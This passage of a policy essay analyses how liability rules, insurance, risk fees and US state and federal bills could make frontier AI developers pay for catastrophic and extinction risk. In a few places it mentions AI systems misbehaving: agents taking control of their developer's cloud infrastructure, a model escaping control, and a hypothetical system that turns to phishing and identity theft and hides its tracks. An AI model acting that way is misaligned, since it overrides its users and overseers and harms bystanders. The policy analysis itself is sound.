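| Yes | 40% | 25% | 0.47 | $4,700 |
| No | 60% | 75% | −0.22 | −$2,200 |

The government could add a flat payment so that nobody loses money by taking part. Prelec's method also gives experts a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

An expert who thinks the risk is high usually takes her own opinion as some evidence that other experts agree. She therefore expects more people to say yes than the group as a whole predicts, so she expects to earn most by saying yes herself. For the same reason, an expert who thinks the risk is low expects to earn most by saying no. This incentive works only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest, so Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. He would also bar participants from polling the experts just before the survey,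 because they would then base their predictions on the poll instead of their private knowledge.

Developers have a financial reason to understate the risk. Suppose the government averages 100 estimates and the fee comes to $80 billion. A developer that answers zero instead of one in a million lowers the average by 1 percent and saves $800 million. Trout's first suggestion is to increase the survey payments until honesty pays better, but in this example the government would have to offer the developer about $800 million to answer honestly.

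Trout's other, more practical suggestion is that the government leave out a developer's own risk estimate when it calculates that developer's fee. A developer would then save nothing by understating the risk, unless its competitors agreed to do the same. Each would be tempted to break such an agreement, since a higher estimate would raise only its competitors' fees. Trout would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. But the chance to raise competitors' fees could also lead developers to exaggerate the risk, which is another reason to have mostly independent experts.

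The survey could draw on information that regulators would struggle to get. A developer could reveal how dangerous it thinks its unreleased work is without giving away the work itself. However, the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if all the experts make the same mistake, the government will pay them for reporting it honestly. Trout says the available studies of the method fit the theory, but he wants more tests.

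### A tax on risk

If an AI system caused a $1 trillion power failure, the government could compensate the victims, and the developer's fee would have worked like an insurance premium. Governments often end up paying for large disasters, so collecting fees beforehand protects their budgets. But Trout notes in a footnote that this reason for charging fees doesn't apply to existential risks, because "governments are also judgment-proof" against them.

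The part of the fee that covers extinction is therefore a *Pigouvian tax*, as Trout calls it, rather than insurance. A Pigouvian tax makes people pay for the harm or risk that their activity imposes on others. It can make developers more careful even if no victim ever receives the money, and the government can spend the money before any extinction occurs.

Trout wants to spend some of this money on safety research, which developers tend to underfund because their competitors can use the results for free. Under a method called *quadratic financing*, developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more contributors. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each gave $1 million, the project would get $25 million, of which $20 million would come from the government.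 If one developer gave $5 million, the government would add nothing. The government would therefore need to check that the five contributors weren't one developer using five names.

### Weil's argument against a flat tax

Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax, but he told AXRP that a similar tax would suit AI less well. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and officials can measure a company's emissions. Lawsuits wouldn't work for climate damage because it would be very hard to trace one person's flooded house to another person's car. With AI, people can often trace an injury to a particular system, but two systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Weil would prefer a "misalignment tax", which would cost careless developers more than careful ones.

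This objection applies to Trout's plan if the survey covers only compute, as his sample question does. Suppose five developers train models of the same size. Each model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, so each developer pays $80 billion. If one developer halves its risk, the average risk falls by a tenth and every developer's fee falls to $72 billion. The careful developer has prevented $40 billion of expected harm but saves only $8 billion, the same as each competitor that did nothing. The survey could cover each developer's safety measures separately, but outside experts might not know enough to answer.

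Weil also argued that if the government could perfectly assess a model's risk before release, it could simply decide whether to allow the release. He accepted that a tax might still be useful if the benefits were uncertain. But under his own plan, a jury would estimate the risk only after a near miss.

### Insurance that increases with capabilities

Weil would require a developer to have insurance before deploying a model. A regulator would set the required coverage according to the worst harm it thought the model could do, so a model with more dangerous capabilities would need more coverage. The developer would then have to find an insurer or raise enough capital from investors to insure itself. If it could do neither, it would not be allowed to deploy the model.

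The developer would start paying for the risk when it deployed the model, and it would have to convince an insurer that the risk was acceptable. The regulator would not have to know how to make the model safe. On the AXRP podcast, Weil named Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as an example of an industry leader who didn't really believe in existential risk. An insurer that did believe in it could still refuse to cover Meta's models.

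Insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay, and they would pay none after an extinction. Compulsory insurance alone would therefore not raise premiums to reflect that risk. Weil's plan would raise them indirectly, because an insurer might have to pay punitive damages after a near miss. Some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurance for punitive damages, so they would have to change their laws.

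The regulator would also have trouble deciding how much cover to require. If it thought a model could kill everyone and required cover for the full harm, the developer would need $80 quadrillion of insurance, which nobody could sell. If it required only what insurers could provide, the policy would leave nearly all of the harm uncovered.

### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*. In his 2025 study, Trout asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. He thinks they have the most room to help with rare, very large accidents that injure people other than the company's customers. Competition, overconfident founders and an inability to pay can all make companies careless about such accidents. Whether insurers actually help depends on several conditions:

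- **The customers.** It costs less to inspect a few large companies than thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention.
- **The risk.** If one accident could ruin an insurer, it can't wait for data on past claims, so it has to study the causes beforehand. Insurers do worse with harm that appears decades later, such as asbestos disease, and with dangers they haven't thought of.
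- **The insurer.** Specialists and *mutuals*, which belong to their policyholders, tend to prevent more losses.
- **The market.** An insurer with few competitors keeps more of the benefit of its own safety research.
- **The law.** Clear, strict liability leaves less to gain from hiring lawyers to avoid blame, so preventing accidents becomes a better investment.

In the studies Trout cites, insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse. Insurers failed to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and affordable terrorism cover became scarce afterward.

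Trout would therefore require insurance only from a few frontier developers, for specific catastrophes. Each would need a minimum of about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological and nuclear harm. From his conversations with insurers, he expects a policy of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. He also expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and would threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't form one.

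At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million, or about one day's revenue for OpenAI at the rate reported in September 2026. That price would hardly change OpenAI's behavior, so most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could measure how risky each AI company's technology is. Trout replies that insurers could still require particular safeguards. They could also charge more to companies with larger operations, which would at least discourage some risky activity.

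Trout disagrees with Weil about self-insurance. Companies often own a *captive*, an insurer that covers only its parent. Trout would bar developers from using one to meet the requirement. He would not let them set aside enough money instead, either, because no outsider would then check their work.

Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover extinction. He still expects insurance for smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction, because some precautions should help with both. Near-miss damages rest on the same assumption, which fails in both cases for a system that behaves well until it can kill everyone.

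### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, based his proposal on the guaranty funds that US states use when an insurance company fails. These funds charge the remaining insurers and use the money to pay claims that the failed company can't. Under Friedman's proposal, if a frontier AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would pay the rest.

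Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it posed. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from the developer's computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. He compares this to the formulas of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and charges banks partly according to their risk.

Suppose a developer causes $300 billion of harm and can pay only $100 billion. A competitor liable for 20 percent of the remaining $200 billion would owe $40 billion. If the chance of the disaster is 1 percent, the competitor's expected liability is $400 million. A safety tool that halved the other developer's risk would reduce that by $200 million, so the competitor could spend $100 million on the tool, give it away and still save money. Without shared liability, the competitor would not have this reason to help.

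Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on standards and hire outside auditors. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have. He would exempt these agreements from antitrust law if necessary, since competitors might otherwise fear being accused of forming a cartel.

To limit moral hazard, Friedman would normally make the responsible developer pay everything it could before anyone else paid. The developer in the example would therefore pay the same $100 billion as it would without the scheme, so its incentive to be careful would improve only if its competitors could influence it. That might be difficult, because developers have good reasons to keep their work secret from each other. The suggested formula also measures size more than care, so a developer might have to shrink to reduce its share.

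Friedman sees a case for exceptions, because bankrupting a developer could interrupt important safety work. For instance, the other developers could lend it the money before it goes bankrupt. Under any arrangement, a court would first have to find the developer liable, and Friedman accepts that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely did.

Sharing liability would help more with catastrophes that leave survivors. If five developers could each pay $100 billion, together they could cover 5 percent of the $10 trillion in damages for a million deaths, compared with 1 percent for one developer. After an extinction, nobody could claim damages and no competitor would be left to pay them. A developer's expected liability for extinction would still be zero, so it would have no new financial reason to watch for that risk.

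### What each plan charges for extinction

The table compares the plans for a developer that can pay at most $100 billion and runs a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The first row assumes a 10 percent chance of a near miss and divides the punitive damages by the compensable harm expected beforehand. The insurance row leaves out punitive damages.

| Plan | Who estimates the risk | When developers pay | If no accident comes first | Expected charge for the extinction risk |
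|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages | A jury | After a near miss | They pay nothing | $10 billion |
| Trout's fee | Experts, including developers | Before each training run | They have already paid | $80 billion |
| Compulsory insurance | A regulator and an insurer | From deployment | They still pay premiums | $0 |
| Shared residual liability | Officials using a formula | After a disaster that one developer can't pay for | They pay nothing | $0 |

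On AXRP, Weil described a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion, while the expected harm is at least $80 billion. If the company's profits reflect the project's benefits to society, it shouldn't go ahead. With the numbers in the table, only Trout's fee would stop it.

But the fee will be wrong if the survey's estimate is wrong. If the true chance of extinction were one in a billion and the experts said one in a million, the fee would stop a project worth $50 billion to prevent $80 million of expected harm. Near-miss damages do less harm when the estimate is too high, because most developers that never have an accident never pay them.

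### Liability or regulation as the main tool

Congress could also tell developers what precautions to take. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that tort law should fill the gaps until Congress does, and support the regulations afterwards. The paper also identifies weaknesses in tort law besides companies' inability to pay for the largest harms. Judges sometimes limit very large liabilities, and a victim might not know that an AI system was involved. Because most cases settle, courts could take years to develop clear rules. Harms such as election interference may leave nobody with an injury that a court would recognise.

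They also see advantages in tort law. It applies to new technologies without a new statute, and companies may find it harder to influence judges in many states than one federal agency. It can also encourage companies to do more than the regulations require.

In his reply that August, Weil argued that liability should be the main tool. He thinks no set of rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability could guarantee safety, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. To address the worry that courts are slow, he asks legislatures to set the liability rules in advance. If AI has large public benefits, he would rather subsidise those directly than let developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

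Weil accepts that liability has gaps. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a system that injured people, nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable. He therefore thinks some direct regulation of openly published models may be justified. He also doubts that private developers could, without government help, protect their systems from hackers working for a powerful state.

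Ramakrishnan returned to the question in his 2026 article, calling liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" because he worries that lawsuits discourage developers from looking for risks. He wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce those risks properly. This partly answers Weil, since an inspector who doesn't know how to make the model safe can still see that a developer has skipped an obvious test.

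The two sides are closer than their argument over the main tool suggests. Under Weil's insurance requirement, a regulator would set the amount of cover and could stop developers without it from deploying a model. He admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation. The case for liability as the main tool is stronger for accidents that developers can pay for, because courts can see what went wrong and charge for the actual harm. For extinction, the case for inspections or a fee in advance is stronger, because neither has to wait for an accident that people survive.

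## AI liability bills from California's SB 1047 onward

Compulsory insurance and a fee on training would require legislation, and in practice so would a rule letting juries award punitive damages against a careful developer. American legislators have written many AI bills since 2024, which differ over who may sue, whether somebody must be hurt first, and how much the winner can collect. As of autumn 2026, no enacted law makes a developer pay damages for a catastrophe it risked but didn't cause.

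### California's SB 1047

California came closest in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer could not release such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or help cause a "critical harm". There were four kinds:

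- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same losses from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

The state's Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules, even if nobody had yet been hurt. A violation could lead to a civil penalty if it caused injury, property damage or theft, or if it posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, damages, and punitive damages under California's usual standard of oppression, fraud or malice.

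The penalty for an imminent risk comes closer than anything else in these bills to a charge for harm that did not happen. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million, or one eight-hundredth of the $80 billion that Weil's formula gives for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. More expensive models tend to be more capable, so the penalty would have been loosely related to the danger. A judge might also have doubted that a one-in-a-million risk was imminent.

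Other parts of the bill dealt with problems that near-miss damages would face. Developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident", such as a model acting on its own or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) escaping, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A court could make a whole corporate group pay if the company had purposely and unreasonably set up its subsidiaries to avoid liability and this would stop the state from collecting. A developer also couldn't use its terms of service to shift liability under the bill to its customers.

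Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

### The Attorney General as plaintiff

A state can sue without waiting for a private victim to do so, as California's suit against OpenAI shows. SB 1047 might have let California sue over incidents with no outside victim, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents took control of part of the company's own cloud infrastructure. The state would have had to show that OpenAI had broken the bill's rules and thereby created an imminent threat to the public.

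Attorneys general choose their cases, have limited budgets and usually face elections. They may well prefer a case with a grieving family to a dispute between experts about a very small probability. A private lawyer who would receive a third of an enormous award has a much stronger reason to take on the dispute about probability. SB 1047 would have left room for private suits as well as the attorney general's, because it did not limit anyone's rights under existing law. Its penalties would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund, so no individual would have received a windfall from them.

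### Laws that require disclosure

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, publish a framework for managing them and issue transparency reports, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A catastrophic risk is one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, but the committee noted that SB 53 only requires them to disclose whether they can.

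Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in that much in about eight minutes, at the revenue rate reported in September 2026. Under New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

A state can collect these penalties even if nobody has been hurt, but only for failing to publish, report or follow a plan. A developer that honestly disclosed a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would owe nothing extra for that risk. The disclosures could still help plaintiffs in other cases, since a published risk assessment would be good evidence for a jury estimating *N*.

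Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires independent auditors to check each year whether the leading developers follow their own safety frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The catastrophic risks the law covers include a model escaping its developer's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits begin in 2028 and that neither California nor New York requires them.

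### Bills to make developers liable

A Rhode Island bill, SB 358, would have helped injured people more directly. Weil helped design it, and *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) explains the gap he wanted to fill with an example. A user tells an AI system to start a profitable internet business. The system decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so that even a careful user would not notice, so the victims can't blame the user. To win against the developer, they would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

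Under SB 358, victims would have to prove that the system's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable however careful it had been. Some torts, such as fraud, depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and many people doubt that an AI system knows or intends anything. The bill would therefore require courts to presume the relevant mental state if they would infer it from similar conduct by a human, though the developer could try to rebut that presumption.

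Rhode Island has not enacted the bill. It would have imposed strict liability, as Weil wants, at least where a system does something wrongful, but it did not provide punitive damages for harm that cannot be compensated. The clinical-trial patients whom the system deceived could have recovered $100,000 each. The patients given wrong doses would have found it harder to recover damages, because an arithmetic mistake is a tort only if it is careless.

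In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court. They could sue a developer for designing a system carelessly, failing to warn about a danger, breaking an express promise, or selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The last claim is a form of strict liability, but the plaintiff would still have to prove a defect. Congress has not passed the bill, and it too would compensate people only for harm that had occurred.

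### The Illinois shield

SB 3444, another Illinois bill, would have protected developers from some of the largest claims. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) in February 2026. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. SB 1047 described autonomous crimes in nearly the same words, but its purpose was to make developers prevent them.

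SB 3444 would exempt a developer from liability for critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it until the model's release, and had published a report summarising its risk assessments. The developer would write the protocol itself. The bill listed topics the protocol had to cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but set no minimum level of safety.

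Under the threshold, a developer could have owed less for causing more harm. At $10 million a life, a negligent developer whose system killed 99 people would owe $990 million, but could owe nothing if the system killed one more person. Weil's clinical trial has exactly 100 seriously ill patients, so the shield could well have applied, and the patients would then have lost even their ordinary compensation of $10 million.

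In April 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) relayed a Wired report that OpenAI supported the bill. The bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that it did not support the liability shield, and that it had backed the bill for other reasons and had been silent on that provision. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, as did Anthropic.

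SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May after extending the committee deadline three times.

### What was left of the shield in SB 813

California considered a different liability shield in SB 813. The first version would have given developers "civil immunity" for harm caused by an AI model if a private organisation approved by the Attorney General had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May 2025 the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Plaintiffs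 in negligence cases already have to prove a lack of reasonable care, so the presumption was a much weaker protection than immunity.

Legislators later removed the presumption too, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 sets up a system for approving expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The exact meaning of this phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, according to a law-firm summary, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

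The clause gives developers little they didn't already have, since a court deciding a negligence case could already hear evidence that the defendant had paid for an independent safety check. It may matter more for punitive damages, because it is hard to accuse a company of malice if it invited outsiders to look for problems and fixed what they found. But if an audit found a serious danger and the developer released the model anyway, the audit could support an accusation of malice.

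On 18 September Newsom asked experts for advice on stronger measures, according to Mondaq. These measures included placing auditors inside AI companies and making developers report more incidents in which they lose control of a model. Wider reporting would make near misses harder to hide.

The table compares the main bills.

| Bill | Status | Who may sue | Must harm come first? | What they may collect |
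|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed, 2024 | Attorney General | No, an imminent risk is enough | Up to 10 or 30 percent of computing cost, damages, and punitive damages for malice |
| SB 53 (California) | Law, 2025 | Attorney General | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, in effect from 2027 | Attorney general | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
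| SB 358 (Rhode Island) | Not enacted | Injured people | Yes | Damages for the harm done |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Not enacted | Injured people and attorneys general | Yes, for damages | Damages for the harm done |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | No floor vote | Nobody, if the developer qualified | It applied only to very large harms | Nothing |
| SB 813 (California) | Law, 2026 | No new right to sue | Not applicable | No new damages |

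### The case for shields

People who want to limit developers' liability worry partly that it is unpredictable. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued in 2025 that differing state rules would stifle innovation and especially burden small developers. According to Weil, Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because norms about AI are still forming, and doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply it consistently.

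Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom OpenAI has since hired, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private bodies under government supervision certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. Developers would know in advance what they had to do, and the government would get safety standards that experts could update faster than a legislature could.

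A liability shield can encourage care if developers qualify for it only by taking precautions. For the developer with $10 billion in the earlier example, an $80 million precaution saved only $50 million under strict liability, so it wasn't worth taking. If the precaution also earned immunity, it would save the developer its entire expected payment of $100 million. A negligence rule has the same effect if everybody knows its standard beforehand. But if the developer could get immunity by publishing and following a weak protocol, as under SB 3444, the precaution would save it nothing.

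Ball's plan therefore depends on the certifiers, who would compete for the business of the companies they certify. SB 813 addresses a similar conflict of interest by forbidding payment that depends on an audit's result, though auditors may charge market rates.

### Weil's answer

Weil agrees with Frazier that governments know little about managing AI risks, but thinks this favors liability. To write a safety rule, legislators have to agree on how large the risk is and what they would give up to reduce it. A liability rule doesn't require that agreement, because a developer whose system turns out to be harmless pays no damages.

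He also argues that a developer has some reason to protect its customers even without lawsuits, because those who dislike a product's risks can switch to a competitor. Bystanders, such as a stranger whose identity the system steals, have no such influence.

Weil replies to concerns about a patchwork of state laws that strict liability gives developers no rules to comply with. A developer doesn't need separate safety programmes for Ohio and Texas, because it pays for the harm it causes in either state. He is right about what developers must do, but the amount they must pay could still vary a great deal between states. Punitive damages for uncompensable harm would make this worse. If patients in two states sued over the same system, each court would have to divide up the same $80 billion. Weil's formula prevents double charging only if both courts use the same estimates of the catastrophic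 risk and of the total ordinary harm.

Weil thinks investors will still fund AI when developers have to pay for the damage it causes, if AI is as promising as he and Frazier believe. This is convincing for ordinary compensation, since a company that can't afford to pay for the harm it causes may not be worth having. Developers can object more reasonably to an $80 billion award based on a probability nobody can measure. But a legislature could reduce that uncertainty without making developers immune, by setting a schedule of charges or a high cap, as Hanson and Trout suggest.

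### Federal pre-emption

Congress could *pre-empt* all these state laws, meaning that federal law would override them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations, which Frazier supported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

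In June 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine child safety and deepfake protections with some form of pre-emption, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. No general pre-emption had become law by September, when Newsom signed SB 813 and called on the federal government to "step forward" with national rules, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported.

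The effect of pre-emption on tort claims depends on its wording. The House moratorium made an exception for generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so an ordinary negligence suit would probably have survived. The moratorium would have blocked state rules that created special liability for AI, including Rhode Island's bill and any statute that added punitive damages for uncompensable AI risks.

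Broader wording could also block ordinary suits. Charles Riegel sued the manufacturer Medtronic after a catheter burst in his coronary artery. Congress had barred states from imposing medical device safety "requirements" that differed from the federal ones. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held 8–1 that negligence and strict liability claims counted as such requirements, at least for devices that had gone through the strictest federal review. Federal law gave Riegel no damages claim to replace them.

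The federal law on prescription drugs has no equivalent clause. The next year the same court let Diana Levine, a musician who had lost part of her arm, keep her award against a drug company even though federal regulators had approved the drug's warning label. In *Silkwood*, the court had likewise allowed punitive damages despite federal nuclear regulation.

If Congress gave AI developers the protection from state-law claims that Medtronic had, the clinical-trial patients could lose their claims, and a court would then have no award to which it could add punitive damages for extinction risk. Congress could instead set a national charge, which would at least avoid the constitutional limit on how far one state can punish. The AI LEAD Act would do neither, but it would let states keep stronger protections of their own.
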